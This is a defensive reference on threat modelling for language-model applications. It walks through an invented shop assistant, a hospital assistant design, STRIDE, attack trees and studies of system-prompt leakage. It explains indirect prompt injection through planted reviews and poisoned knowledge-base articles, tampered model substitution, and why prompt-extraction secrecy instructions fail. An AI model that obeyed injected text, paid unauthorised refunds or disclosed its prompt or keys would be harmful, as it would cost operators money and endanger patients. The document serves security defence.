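# Threat modelling for applications built on language models

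## What a threat model of a language-model application contains

A threat model is a structured account of a system's assets, adversaries, entry points, possible harms and controls. Security engineers usually write one at the design stage, when they can still move a check or drop a feature. A language-model application is a product, such as a customer-service chat or a system that sorts incoming email, that contains a large language model (a program that generates text one fragment at a time). The developer trains the model, the operator builds or runs the application, and the user types into it.

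The threat model is the operator's document, and it covers the whole product. *LLM in the Middle* (Moia, Sanz and colleagues, 2025), a review of 198 works on attacks and defences, defines the system to protect as the model plus the software around it, such as the user interface, the databases and the code that processes inputs and outputs. Jailbreaks, inputs that get a model to break the behavioural rules its developer trained into it, are one part of the threat model. If a company's assistant can spend money or open customer records, another threat would probably cost the company more.

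### One message through a support assistant

An invented shop that sells kitchen equipment runs a support assistant on its website, which customers reach through a web chat window. The application places a system prompt, which contains the operator's instructions, before the user's message, and the user does not normally see it. The shop's instructions are to give refunds only for damaged goods less than 30 days after purchase, and to refer any refund above £100 to a member of staff. A document store holds help articles, the returns policy and customers' product reviews. The assistant also has two tools, which are functions in the shop's software that the model can request. One looks up orders and the other pays refunds.

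A logged-in customer writes that her £38 kettle arrived cracked and that she wants her money back. Her message takes this path:

1. Input: the browser sends the message to the shop's server, with a session token that identifies the customer.
2. Retrieval: the server searches the document store for passages close to the message and picks out two paragraphs of the returns policy and one review of the same kettle. Engineers call this step, together with the answer that follows from it, retrieval-augmented generation (RAG).
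3. Assembly: the server joins the system prompt, descriptions of the two tools, the earlier chat, the retrieved passages and the new message into one sequence of text, the context window.
4. Model output: the model generates a continuation. Here it is a line in a fixed format that requests an order lookup, and the customer never sees it.
5. Tool call: ordinary program code on the server recognises the format, runs the lookup and adds the result to the context window. The model runs again and outputs a request for a £38 refund. The refund tool pays, and a third run produces the reply.
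6. Display: the browser renders the reply, including any links or images in it.
7. Log: the server stores the message, the passages, the tool calls and the reply, and support staff can look at them later.

The model never accesses the order database or the payment system directly. It produces text, and the server's code turns some of that text into actions. So far, the operator has written the £100 rule only as a sentence in the system prompt, and no code enforces it.

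### Assets, entry points and boundaries

An asset is anything the operator wants to protect, such as the shop's money and its customers' addresses and order histories. Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* advises teams to list assets before they think about attacks, and to include users' safety, their trust in the output, and the integrity of prompts and actions. Teams tend to under-protect the abstract assets. The shop should also list the correctness of what customers hear about returns. An adversary is a person who wants to take or damage an asset. An entry point is a place where outside text or data gets in. The shop's entry points include the chat window and the review form, which is easy to overlook because the shop built it for a different purpose.

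To find the rest, analysts draw a data-flow diagram. *Introducing the Cyber-Physical Data Flow Diagram to Improve Threat Modelling* (2026) lists the notation's four elements: processes (running code), data stores, external entities (people, or code outside the operator's control) and the data flows that connect them. In the shop, the external entities are the customer, the review writers and the payment provider. The processes are the chat server, the document search, the model and the two tools, and the stores are the document store, the order database and the log. Real diagrams can be larger. In *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems*, Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues (2026) diagrammed a system that turns customers' emails into market reports, using 10 processes, 7 stores, 27 flows and 2 external entities.

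Security analysts later added the trust boundary, a line where data passes between parts with different privileges or owners. Microsoft's *Evaluate application threats with threat modeling* requires authentication, authorisation and validation for every flow that crosses one. *Trust Boundary Semantic Gaps* (2026) places the boundary where security assumptions change between sender and receiver, so the receiver must work out what an arriving item proves. In the case of the refund tool, a refund request from the model proves only that the model generated it, not that the customer is owed the money or even that she asked for it.

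| Trust boundary in the shop | What crosses it | A check the shop's code could make |
|---|---|---|
| Customer and chat server | Messages in, replies out | Login; a filter on links and images in replies |
| Review writers and document store | Reviews, which may later reach the context window | A search index without reviews |
| Model and tools | Requests for lookups and refunds | Refund conditions, a cap, staff approval |
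| Order database and model | Names, addresses, order histories | A lookup that returns only the logged-in customer's orders |
| Chat server and log | Whole conversations, with personal data | Access rights for staff, deletion dates |

*Threat Modeling LLM Applications*, an early attempt at such a drawing by the security consultant GTKlondike, treats the line between the outside world and the model as two-way. Users can steer the model's output, so the application should trust the output no more than the input. GTKlondike also puts access control on the data source itself, reasoning that a language model has no concept of authorisation.

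Once the diagram is done, the analyst usually checks it against STRIDE, a list of six threat types that *TRACE* (2026) credits to Kohnfelder and Garg at Microsoft. The definitions below follow Microsoft's *Perform secure design review and threat modeling*.

| Threat | Meaning | In the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | A false claim of identity | Someone chats from another customer's account |
| Tampering | Unauthorised change to data | Someone alters the returns policy in the document store |
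| Repudiation | Denial of one's own action | A customer denies requesting a refund, and the log has no record of the tool call |
| Information disclosure | Sensitive data in the wrong hands | A reply contains another customer's address |
| Denial of service | Overload that stops the service | A script sends huge messages until the shop hits its usage limit |
| Elevation of privilege | Rights a person should not have | A customer gets a £400 refund with no staff approval |

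STRIDE has known weaknesses. According to *TRACE*, threats multiply on large diagrams, the results depend on the quality of the drawing, and the categories leave out who the actor is and whether anyone authorised the action. For refunds, authorisation is the main concern. Adapting STRIDE to AI can also narrow its categories. *STRIDE-AI* (Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz, 2026) maps elevation of privilege to jailbreaking, which means bypassing a model's safety training. The older meaning suits the shop better, because the shop's risk is that someone obtains £400 they have no right to. The definition in Moia and colleagues, "unauthorized control of model or system resources", covers both meanings.

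### One channel for instructions and data

None of these boundaries divides the context window. In the kettle conversation, the model processes the shop's instructions, a stranger's review and the customer's complaint as a single sequence of text fragments, or tokens. Developers can mark the parts and train models to give instructions priority over anything in the data that resembles an instruction. But that priority is a learned tendency, and the model has no separate mechanism to enforce it.

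Prompt injection, which is text that makes a model act against the operator's intent, exploits this gap. The injection is direct when an attacker types it into the chat window, and indirect when it arrives in a document, email or web page. The distinction can be unclear. Moia and colleagues describe an attack in which a user copies text from a malicious website, with instructions hidden by formatting, and pastes it into a chat, so the injection arrives in the victim's own message.

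People who know web security tend to compare prompt injection with SQL injection, in which an attacker types a fragment of a database command into a form field and careless code pastes it into a query. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) in December 2025, David C calls the comparison dangerous because it leads people to expect the wrong remedy. Parameterised queries fix SQL injection by sending the command and the user's value to the database separately, so that the database engine can never interpret the value as a command. This works because databases treat commands and values differently, whereas a language model predicts the next token from all the tokens so far, whoever wrote them. In David C's example, a recruiter's system scores CVs, and a candidate hides a line of text in the CV that steers the model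 towards approval. The model has no separate input where the recruiter could have put the CV to stop that line from having any effect.

David C instead compares the language model to what security engineers call a "confused deputy", a program with high privileges that makes a request on behalf of someone with lower ones. The shop's model fits, since it can request refunds and a review writer cannot. Engineers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but he calls the language model an "inherently confusable deputy". He says flatly in one place that the risk can't be mitigated, and less certainly in another that there is a good chance it never will be in the way SQL injection was. The weaker claim is enough for a threat model, because the operator has to design around the models that exist. He therefore mainly emphasizes safeguards outside the model, including designs that separate instructions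 from data in the surrounding program.

Prompt-level defences help. Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz tested a chatbot running on Llama-3-8b, a small and by now old model, that took customers' emails into its context window. They sent 50 adversarial prompts three times each and counted an attack as successful if the reply left the chatbot's scope, disclosed the system prompt or contained prohibited content. The success rate fell from 80% to 15% after they stripped markup from retrieved text and wrapped the text in labelled delimiters. This is one sandbox test, and the rate would surely differ elsewhere. Still, if each attempt had an independent 15% chance of success, an attacker would have about an 80% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. Repeated attempts leave traces, which is why David C wants operators to log failed tool calls.

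He also passes on a simple rule from an exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. If the shop applied this rule strictly, its assistant would lose the refund tool whenever a review entered the context window, so it looks easier to remove reviews from the search index.

### Why a test of the model alone misses the refund

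A jailbreak test gives a model a list of forbidden requests and counts how often the output contains prohibited content. The result is useful to the developer but gives the shop little information. A line requesting a £95 refund on an order contains nothing that a developer would train a model to refuse, and the assistant produces such lines for good reasons every day. Whether a particular request is wrong depends on facts outside the text, such as whether the kettle cost only £38 or the order belongs to somebody else. A jailbreak test can't account for these facts if it includes no orders or refund tool.

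Suppose the shop runs the same model in three versions of the assistant, and the same injected text succeeds in each. Without tools, the model can at most generate a false promise of a refund, which may annoy a customer but moves no money. With an unrestricted order lookup, it can put another customer's address into a reply. With the refund tool, it can issue a refund, which costs the shop money. David C's general rule is that the impact of an injection is the worst that an attacker could do with direct access to the same tools.

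The sandbox chatbot shows how much this matters when interpreting test results. In one successful attack, the chatbot told the attacker they had administrator rights and printed a list of accounts. Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz present this as command execution, but they describe no account tool or user database behind the chatbot, so the model may have made up the list. The same reply from an application connected to such a tool or database would be a serious breach.

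Moia and colleagues make a similar argument. They apply STRIDE to four deployments and score the severity of each threat. For an agent that processes email, they include the threat that an attacker could use a hidden instruction in a message to run code of their choice, and score it 7.1 out of 10. They do not list this threat for a chatbot with no access to outside resources. The scores are expert judgement, and they did not test one model with and without tools to compare the damage. Their reasoning seems sound without that experiment, though an experiment would show how often the worst case happens.

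Threat-modelling methods can miss the same kind of risk that jailbreak tests miss. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues applied three methods for AI systems to their email-to-report system and compared the results with a list of ten risks from OWASP, a software-security foundation. Two of the methods flagged prompt injection. None flagged system prompt leakage or excessive agency, which is OWASP's term for giving a model more power to act than it needs. Excessive agency is the risk most relevant to the shop's refund tool. The study covered only one system, and the researchers counted a match only where the correspondence was clear, so they may have undercounted.

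### Names for the failures, and who causes them

Six kinds of failure deserve separate names:

- System prompt disclosure is a user's recovery of the hidden instructions, word for word or in substance. In the shop, it would reveal the amount above which a person looks at a refund.
- Retrieval override happens when retrieved text displaces the operator's instructions or correct knowledge, or when a user gets the application to ignore the documents it should answer from. A planted review that supplants the returns policy is one example.
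- Workflow bypass means getting an application to skip or reorder a required step, such as an identity check, a payment or an approval. A customer who talks the assistant into a refund before the order lookup has done it.
- Over-compliance means carrying out a request that the application should have refused or questioned, without any trick by the user. A customer asks for her money back on a two-year-old kettle, and the assistant pays.
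- Data leakage is the passage of information to someone with no right to it, through a reply, a tool call or a log. Another customer's address in the chat window is the plainest case.
- A harmful hallucination is a false statement in the model's output that somebody relies on to their cost. If the assistant gives a 90-day returns period that does not exist, a customer may send the kettle back too late.

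The first four names are descriptive labels, not a standard taxonomy. According to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, OWASP's 2026 list has headings such as "hidden context exposure". The four labels also overlap, since a single planted review could both override the returns policy and bypass the approval step.

The same harm calls for different controls depending on who is behind it. A malicious user works through the chat directly, can try repeatedly, and may have logged in under a real name. A malicious third party who plants the attack in a review never opens the chat, so a login check on the chat doesn't stop them, and an innocent customer triggers the attack. Moia and colleagues also include insiders, people at the operator or its cloud provider who have privileged access.

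Other failures involve no adversary. Microsoft lists users who overestimate the system, users who apply its output outside the intended context, and users who accept errors because the design makes them hard to spot. GTKlondike left hallucination off the list of vulnerabilities, arguing that these models simply generate likely text, but still told security professionals to plan around it. For the shop, the classification makes no difference, because a customer given the false returns period loses £38 either way. Scale matters more. Microsoft points out that behaviour seen once in a million interactions may occur thousands of times a day in a global product, so it ranks threats by impact and considers likelihood only when deciding how to respond.

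### Five questions for every case

Suppose a reviewer of the £38 kettle plants text in a review, and customers who then complain about the kettle receive £95 each. An operator can use five questions to break this incident into parts that it can find on its own diagram.

1. Who supplied the text? A reviewer did, with no access to the assistant. The customers in the chat did nothing wrong.
2. Which trust boundary did it cross? It crossed from the review writers into the document store, possibly months before any of the chats, and retrieval then carried it into the context window.
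3. What could the model reach? It could reach the refund tool, which accepted any amount in the model's request.
4. Where did the harm come out? The money left through the payment provider. Someone reading only the chat transcripts might find nothing but polite replies.
5. Which control outside the model would have stopped it? A refund tool that takes the price from the order record would have paid £38, whatever amount the model's output contained.

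## A healthcare assistant modelled from its data-flow diagram

A hospital assistant has more to protect than a kettle shop's assistant because a wrong answer can injure somebody. In *Cyber Threat Modeling of an LLM-Based Healthcare System* (2025), Nagaraja and Bahsi drew a data-flow diagram of such an assistant and applied STRIDE to it. In 2026 they published two further papers that score the threats. The assistant exists only as a design, adapted from openCHA, an open-source framework for health chatbots, and the papers report no attack on a running version. They are useful because they show each step from the diagram to the risk scores before and after controls, so a reader can check the analysis.

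### The assistant and its eight boundaries

A patient or doctor types a question into a web application, which passes it to the orchestrator, the code that organises the work around the model. Within the orchestrator, a task executor fetches the information needed to answer the question, which may be the patient's record from the hospital's healthcare platform, or results from an outside translator, a medical knowledge base or a set of analysis models. A task planner decides on the steps and writes the prompts for the model. The executor and planner both keep intermediate results in a store called the data pipeline. The model's answer returns through the orchestrator to the web application. Separately, a deployment process collects new model versions from a third-party repository, and a monitoring process logs how the model performs.

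The full diagram has 5 external entities, 7 processes, 4 data stores and 33 data flows. Nagaraja and Bahsi draw 8 trust boundaries on it.

| Boundary | Inside it | What crosses it |
|---|---|---|
| User | Patients and doctors | Questions to the web application |
| Healthcare platform | The platform, the patient database | Requests for patient records |
| External resources | Translator, knowledge base, analysis models | Exchanges with the orchestrator |
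| Orchestrator | Task executor, task planner, data pipeline | Exchanges with the web application, the platform, the external resources and the model |
| LLM interaction | The model | Prompts and responses |
| External communication | The third-party repository | New model versions |
| Model management | Deployment process, model store | Versions from the repository, exchanges with the model |
| Data logging and metrics | Monitoring process, log store | Performance data and logs from the model |

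### STRIDE applied to each element

Nagaraja and Bahsi use STRIDE per element, a variant from Adam Shostack's 2014 textbook. It pairs each kind of element in the diagram with the threat types that can affect it, so the analyst has a fixed set of questions for each box and arrow. They give one worked example for each kind of element.

| Worked element | Threat types | Some of the threats they list |
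|---|---|---|
| External entity: the user | Spoofing, repudiation | An attacker logs in with a stolen password; poor logs let someone deny changing a record |
| Data flow: user to web application | Tampering, information disclosure, denial of service | Prompt injection; an eavesdropper reads a patient's symptoms; a flood of queries |
| Data store: the data pipeline | Tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service | Altered patient data leads to a wrong analysis; an attacker deletes the log entries |
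| Process: the model | All six | Someone poses as the task planner and sends prompts; a reply carries a script that runs in the patient portal |

Across the whole diagram, this gives 167 pairs of element and threat type, 99 of which involve data flows. Nagaraja and Bahsi reduce the work by treating a data flow as suspect only if it crosses a boundary.

How an analyst draws the model also determines which threats she checks for. Nagaraja and Bahsi considered drawing it as a data store, which would have left out spoofing and elevation of privilege. They chose a process because their hospital runs an unmodified third-party model on its own servers. They write that if the hospital had called a provider's model over the internet, they would have drawn it as an external entity and looked mainly at spoofing and repudiation. The model's row would then have omitted tampering, the category under which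 they list indirect prompt injection. Many operators do call a provider's model, and they should probably still draw it as a process.

### Three families of threat

The threats come from MITRE ATLAS (a public catalogue of attack techniques against AI systems), OWASP's list of risks, and ordinary network security. Nagaraja and Bahsi sort them into three families. Conventional threats target the infrastructure, adversarial machine-learning threats target the model itself, and conversational threats work through the text that the model reads. The three families move through the diagram differently, as one example of each shows.

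In a conventional attack, someone tries passwords leaked from another website until one opens a doctor's account. The login crosses the user boundary. The web application then requests records across the healthcare platform boundary, and the patient database returns them because the request appears to come from a doctor. The attack doesn't involve the language model, and a second login factor would probably stop it.

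In the adversarial scenario, an attacker poses as the third-party repository and supplies a tampered model. The deployment process fetches it across the external communication and model management boundaries and puts it in the model store. The tampered model then replaces the real one inside the LLM interaction boundary. It may behave like the original on most inputs and misbehave only in particular clinical situations, so routine tests could miss it. To defend against this, the hospital checks each version's digital signature before installing it.

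*Conversational.* An attacker adds text to an article in the external knowledge base. Later, a patient asks about an infection. The task executor fetches the article across the external resources and orchestrator boundaries, the task planner places it in a prompt, and the prompt crosses the LLM interaction boundary. Although the model can read the patient's allergies in her record, the added text leads it to recommend an antibiotic she is allergic to. The patient asked an honest question and received the harmful advice in an ordinary reply, and the attacker never had an account. Code that compares every recommended drug with the allergy list would catch the error, whatever text the model had read.

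Nagaraja and Bahsi put hallucination out of scope, which is a large omission for a hospital. They assume that the model's outputs are trustworthy, although their own boundary table treats data leaving the model as untrusted. As a result, their threat model includes misdiagnosis by the assistant only when an attack causes it.

### From a list of threats to a tree

Attackers often have to carry out several threats in sequence. Someone who wants to copy the model's parameters, for instance, may first have to break into a server. An attack tree represents such sequences, with the attacker's goal at the root, the ways of reaching it branching out below, and single steps at the leaves. An OR node requires any one of its branches, while an AND node requires all of them. An attack-defence tree adds the controls and attaches each one to the step it makes harder. Nagaraja and Bahsi also use a sequential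 AND, in which the attacker must gain some kind of access before carrying out the attack.

They build trees for three goals: intervening in medical procedures, leaking health records and disrupting access to them. The root of the first tree has five branches, any of which is enough:

- Prompt injection: the attacker gains control of the channel that carries prompts, then sends text that steers the model.
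- Session mismanagement: the attacker takes over someone's session, or inherits memory that the orchestrator failed to clear.
- Orchestration errors: the attacker adds, reorders or misdirects tasks, for example to skip an approval.
- Model tampering: the attacker poisons, replaces or copies the model.
- Interception: the attacker alters messages between the user and the web application.

*Goal-Driven Risk Assessment for LLM-Powered Systems* (Nagaraja and Bahsi, 2026) scores each outcome in this tree by multiplying a likelihood from 1 to 5 by an impact from 1 to 5. Likelihood depends on how much clinical knowledge and technical skill an attacker needs for the most feasible path to the outcome. Impact ranges from no clinical harm to life-threatening harm. Misdiagnosis of a critical illness scores 4 × 5 = 20, corrupted medication advice 4 × 4 = 16, unauthorised procedures 3 × 4 = 12, and one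 patient's data leaking into another's consultation 3 × 3 = 9. Prompt injection is the easiest path to the two highest-scoring outcomes.

### One branch before and after controls

To compare controls, Nagaraja and Bahsi (2026), in *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?*, switch to the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), an industry standard that rates software flaws from 0 to 10. Part of a CVSS score is exploitability, a measure of how easy an attack is:

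E = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI

AV is the attack vector (whether the attacker can work over a network), AC is attack complexity, PR is the privileges required, and UI is whether a user must do something. An attack that anyone can launch remotely, with low complexity and no help from a user, scores the maximum of about 3.89 (8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85).

The prompt injection branch has five ways to gain control of the prompt channel: malware on the user's device (3.89), a stolen login (2.84), a malicious user (2.84), interception (2.22) and a stolen access key (2.07). A higher score means an easier attack. The attacker will choose the easiest option, so the OR node takes the highest score, 3.89. The injection itself also scores 3.89. A sequence is only as easy as its hardest step, so the path takes the lower of the two scores, which is again 3.89. Adding 3.60 for a serious loss of integrity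 and rounding up gives 7.5 out of 10.

A control lowers one or more of the factors. For example, binding a session to the user's device raises the complexity and the privileges required. Nagaraja and Bahsi assume that if most of the five routes have become complex, the injection has too.

| Controls added | Gaining the channel | Injecting the text | Whole path | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.89 | 3.89 | 3.89 | 7.5 |
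| Device binding only | 2.84 | 3.89 | 2.84 | 6.5 |
| Controls on all five routes | 1.62 | 2.22 | 1.62 | 5.3 |
| Prompt guardrails only | 3.89 | 2.22 | 2.22 | 5.9 |
| Controls on all five routes, plus human approval | 1.62 | 1.62 | 1.62 | 5.3 |

The guardrails here normalise incoming text, put it in delimited fields and filter out instructions that try to override earlier ones. Their cost is fairly low, at 1 to 3 on a four-point scale.

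Human approval of high-impact actions has the highest cost rating, 4, and leaves the score at 5.3. Nagaraja and Bahsi count this result as an advantage of the method because it helps teams avoid redundant controls, though they still recommend approval as a last resort. Approval might nevertheless be the most valuable control in the table for the patient, because a clinician who reviews the recommendation can stop a wrong prescription however the attacker got in.

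The method undervalues approval because it holds impact constant. Nagaraja and Bahsi recognise that some controls limit damage, such as restricting the data the model can access, but their calculation leaves them out. If the hospital removed the assistant's ability to order procedures, the score would still be 7.5. By design, logging and alerts don't change the score either. Operators of applications with tools should therefore rescore impact after each control.

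### Text that stays dangerous inside a boundary

In the 2025 paper, components inside the same boundary trust each other, and the analyst generally leaves them out. *Goal-Driven Risk Assessment* goes further and assumes that flows inside a boundary are secure. This seems reasonable for the healthcare platform and its database, where the main worry is somebody gaining access to the connection.

Checking data only when it crosses a trust boundary isn't enough for text that a model will read. In the knowledge-base attack, the analyst checks the article when it enters the orchestrator. The task executor may then write it to the data pipeline, and the task planner combines it with the system's instructions and the patient's record, all within the same boundary. Encryption, logins and integrity checks could work perfectly at every step and the attack would still succeed, because nobody altered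 the article after it arrived. The analyst can check again when the prompt crosses to the model, but by then the outside text is part of a longer sequence and may carry no reliable label. The failure happens inside the model, where the diagram shows no data flows to inspect.

Nagaraja and Bahsi don't follow their own rule strictly. They check the data pipeline for tampering, and their later trees include poisoned orchestrator memory. A careful analyst could therefore find this attack with their method, but the boundary rule makes it easier to miss. A better rule would be to label each flow with the least trusted author of the text in it, and keep that label when the text is stored and retrieved.

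A related flaw is that the tree puts direct and indirect injection behind the same five routes, all of which run through a user, an access key or the web session. Someone who edits the knowledge base needs none of them. Stronger logins, device binding and encrypted connections do not prevent that edit, yet in the table they lower the whole branch's score to 5.3. If the indirect attack had its own path, with the 3.89 that Nagaraja and Bahsi give it, the branch would stay at 7.5 unless planting the text, a step they do not score, turned out to be difficult.

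### What the scores rest on

The researchers chose the likelihoods, from 1 to 5, by their own judgement, and they list validation by clinicians and security practitioners as future work. Their scale reserves a 5 for exploits that are trivial or already seen in the field. They give prompt injection a 4 but cite its ease and its visibility in real deployments, which sounds more like a 5. That one-point change would raise the misdiagnosis risk from 20 to 25. They also rate corrupted medication advice below misdiagnosis on impact, although the wrong dose of a heart drug can kill.

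The CVSS scores are less objective than they look, because each step is scored from similar, publicly recorded flaws in other products, or by analogy where no close match exists. The scores measure how easy an attack is, and an operator needs incident data to estimate how often anyone tries it. They also barely separate the threats, since 13 of the 15 branches across the three goals score 7.5 before controls. Nagaraja and Bahsi explain that most of the attacks share the same assumptions (remote, easy, no privileges needed) and that each goal is given only one serious kind of impact. They advise readers to use the scores to compare controls and the tree to find weaknesses.

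The two scoring systems give different results, even though the same researchers applied both to the same assistant. On the five-point scale, prompt injection gets a likelihood of 4 and model tampering gets a 2 or 3, because tampering usually requires a break-in or an insider. Under CVSS, both get 3.89. A hospital that used only CVSS might spend as much on model signatures as on prompt injection.

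A fixed score is also a poor fit for a language model. An ordinary software flaw can be exploited almost every time the conditions are right, but the same injected text can succeed in one run and fail in the next. CVSS has only two settings for complexity, low and high, so guardrails that stop nearly every injection could get the same rating as guardrails that stop a third of them. The formula doesn't include the number of attempts. The real success rate may also change each time the hospital installs a new model version, while the score stays the same.

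Researchers can measure that rate. Lee, Jun and colleagues (2025), in *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*, simulated 216 dialogues between patients and commercial models. Injections succeeded in 94.4% of trials, and in 91.7% of the extremely high-harm scenarios, which included recommending drugs such as thalidomide that are dangerous in pregnancy. This rate covers only what happens after the text reaches the model, so it could replace the score for the injection step but not the score for gaining the channel. Newer models may resist injection better, but a hospital could repeat such a test on its own assistant after every update and report a range over many runs.

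Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz measured a success rate in their sandbox, then converted it back into fixed scores. Their likelihood score fell from 4 to 2 after the defences, so with an impact of 5 the risk fell from 20 to 10. But their likelihood scale is based on how much expertise and tooling an attack takes, so it gives no basis for scoring a 15% success rate as a 2.

### What the adapted schemes add

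Several groups have modified STRIDE to fit AI, and two unrelated schemes share the name STRIDE-AI. The older one, from *Modeling Threats to AI-ML Systems Using STRIDE* (Mauri and Damiani, 2022), starts from the assets that a machine-learning pipeline produces and uses at each stage. It uses failure mode and effects analysis, an engineering method for identifying how each part of a system can fail and what would follow. Mauri and Damiani evaluated the scheme with a case study. It should help a team that trains its own models, but it predates most of the products this reference covers.

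Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz reinterpret all six categories for AI. For example, spoofing includes a fake model service that collects users' prompts, and repudiation means that an output can't be traced to its source. They add a six-phase assessment with a web tool. They also ask analysts to mark "probabilistic trust boundaries" on the diagram, which is a sensible reminder that outputs vary, but they give no method for assigning a probability to a boundary.

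The sandbox test is the paper's only validation, and the paper gives few details about it. Before the defences were added, attack success rates ranged from 70% for direct jailbreaks to 90% for attacks split across several fragments. Afterwards, they ranged from 10% to 20%. Each category had 10 prompts and 30 runs, but some of the published rates, such as 75%, do not correspond to a whole number of prompts or runs, so they must be rounded. The paper acknowledges that different analysts might score the same risk differently.

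*ASTRIDE* (Bandara, Hass and colleagues, 2025) keeps STRIDE's six categories and adds a seventh for attacks specific to AI agents, covering prompt injection, poisoned context, unsafe tool calls and interference with the model's reasoning. For the hospital, the new category would put the knowledge-base attack and its consequences under one heading. That makes the attack harder to overlook, but STRIDE could already classify it as tampering.

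Bandara and colleagues' larger aim is to automate threat modelling. In their system, three models that can interpret images each list threats from the architecture diagram, and a fourth merges the lists. They claim a significant improvement in accuracy, but the evidence is weak. They trained the three image models on about 1,200 synthetic diagrams, and the training curves showed signs of overfitting, meaning that a model learns its training examples better than the general pattern. The rest of the evaluation consists of example outputs. In one, a model that found only prompt injection before training also found poisoned context and an unsafe tool call afterwards. They don't report what share of real threats the system finds, or how many of its findings are false. Until someone measures both on diagrams of real systems, a team should use it for suggestions and also do its own analysis.

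### Threat modelling at a small firm

The email-to-report system that Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues diagrammed belongs to a small German firm where three of the co-authors work. Their July 2026 study is one of the few to try threat-modelling methods on a company's own product. They searched the literature in June 2025 and found 337 papers, eight of which described suitable methods. They picked three methods that target generative AI and applied them to the parts of the system that use a language model. They then wrote up the results for seven of the firm's developers, who rated each method on a six-point scale for qualities such as usefulness and effort.

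The methods were strongest on threats to the model and its inputs. Nine categories on OWASP's list applied to the system, and all three methods missed the same five: system prompt leakage, excessive agency, supply-chain weaknesses, misinformation and improper output handling, which means passing the model's output to other software without checking it. A year earlier, Nagaraja and Bahsi had noticed that MITRE ATLAS had no direct equivalent for output handling or excessive agency, so they added both from OWASP by hand.

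The ThreatFinderAI method has its own notation, so the researchers had to redraw the system and then translate the results back, and the two versions did not always match one to one. A third of another method, ADMIn, covers attacks on models, which have limited relevance to a firm that buys access to someone else's model.

The developers still rated ThreatFinderAI highest on every quality, perhaps because it was the only method with a software tool. They gave all three methods their lowest marks for finding threats that involve people, such as staff who trust a wrong output. These are first impressions from seven people at one company, who read a report about the methods but never applied them. Their requests are probably more informative than their ratings. They wanted templates, a short training session, clear ownership of each threat and a link to their existing ticketing system. One developer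 said the link alone "would make a huge difference".

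## System prompt disclosure: 1,200 live applications and the OpenEvidence lawsuits

System prompt leakage, which all three methods missed at the German firm, is among the easiest failures to cause. An attacker needs only access to the chat, because the model can reproduce any text in its context window. Researchers broadly agree that live applications leak their prompts but disagree about how much harm a leak does.

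### Leaks on six commercial platforms

*Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications* (Yang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested 1,200 publicly accessible applications, 200 on each of six platforms. On OpenAI's GPT Store and Quora's Poe, an application is mostly a system prompt written for an existing model. ByteDance's Coze and the agent builders of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent also let people attach tools and workflows. The researchers took extraction queries from open security communities and sent each one to each application ten times, to allow for variation between runs.

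Outsiders cannot check a suspected leak against the hidden prompt, so the researchers asked the developer to confirm it whenever they could find contact details. Otherwise, they counted a leak only if at least 7 of the 10 replies had similar content and two researchers, working separately, then agreed that the logs showed a leak. Consistent replies are weaker evidence than a developer's confirmation, because a model can invent much the same plausible prompt several times.

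By this standard, 1,064 of the 1,200 applications leaked, or about 89%. Rates ranged from 81.0% to 93.5% across individual platforms, which the researchers do not name. The leaked prompts varied considerably in what they revealed. The application counts below are calculated from the published percentages and rounded.

| Content of the leaked prompt | Share of leaking applications | Applications |
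|---|---|---|
| Task instructions and rules | 100% | 1,064 |
| Workflow details, such as tool names and parameters | 5.1% | about 54 |
| Knowledge-base content, including private documents | 4.7% | about 50 |
| The developer's personal details | 2.9% | about 31 |
| Access secrets, such as API keys and private addresses | 1.6% | about 17 |
| Defence rules for the underlying model | 0.8% | about 9 |

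The last five shares add up to 15.1%. Some prompts may fall into more than one category, so at least about 85% of the leaking applications revealed only their task instructions.

One of the 17 or so applications with access secrets was a popular travel planner. Its developer had put the key for Amap, a mapping service, into the system prompt so that the model could request routes. The extraction query came from an ordinary user and crossed the boundary between user and application like any other message. The key was in the model's context window, so the model could include it in the reply, and did. Anyone with the key can use Amap on the developer's account. If the developer had kept the key in the server's code and added it only when that code called Amap, a leak of the whole prompt would not have given anyone access to the account.

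All six platforms acknowledged the findings. Alibaba and Baidu classed them as medium-severity vulnerabilities. OpenAI's public policy is that model safety problems fit poorly into a bug bounty programme, because they are not separate bugs that can be fixed directly.

### Why secrecy instructions fail

In about 550 of the leaking applications (about 52%), the developer had included an instruction to keep the prompt secret. Such instructions often fail, but we can't tell how often they work, because the prompts of the 136 applications that didn't leak are still hidden and nobody can check whether a larger share of them included one.

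In *Just Ask*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran a controlled comparison on four frontier models whose system prompts they knew, and measured how close in meaning each recovered prompt was to the real one. A plain instruction not to reveal the prompt reduced this similarity by 6.0%. An instruction that also described known types of attack reduced it by 18.4%, which still leaves most of the content exposed.

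Yang and colleagues explain the failure by what they call attention drift. When a model generates a token, its attention mechanism gives every earlier token a weight, which determines how much that token contributes to the next one. They compare the weight on the secrecy instruction with the weight on the attacker's query:

DAR = A_def / (A_def + A_adv)

A_def is the reply's average attention to the tokens of the secrecy instruction, and A_adv is its average attention to the tokens of the attack. At a ratio of 0.5 the two get equal weight, and near 0 the instruction has almost no influence. The researchers combined 10 system prompts, 200 attacks and 100 secrecy instructions into 200,000 test cases for each of three small open models. Successful attacks tended to have lower ratios than failed ones, and the difference was already present at the first token of the reply.

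They then traced the gap to the step where the model scores each earlier token by how well it matches the token it is about to generate. Before any attention is computed, the model's internal representations of the two groups of tokens are about equally strong. The attacker's words are closer in meaning to a reply to the attacker, so more of them get a non-negative score. In Mistral-7B, 8.7% of the attack's tokens did, against 5.8% of the instruction's. The softmax function then turns the scores into weights by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total, which magnifies small differences. A token with a score of 3 gets about 7.4 times the weight of a token with a score of 1.

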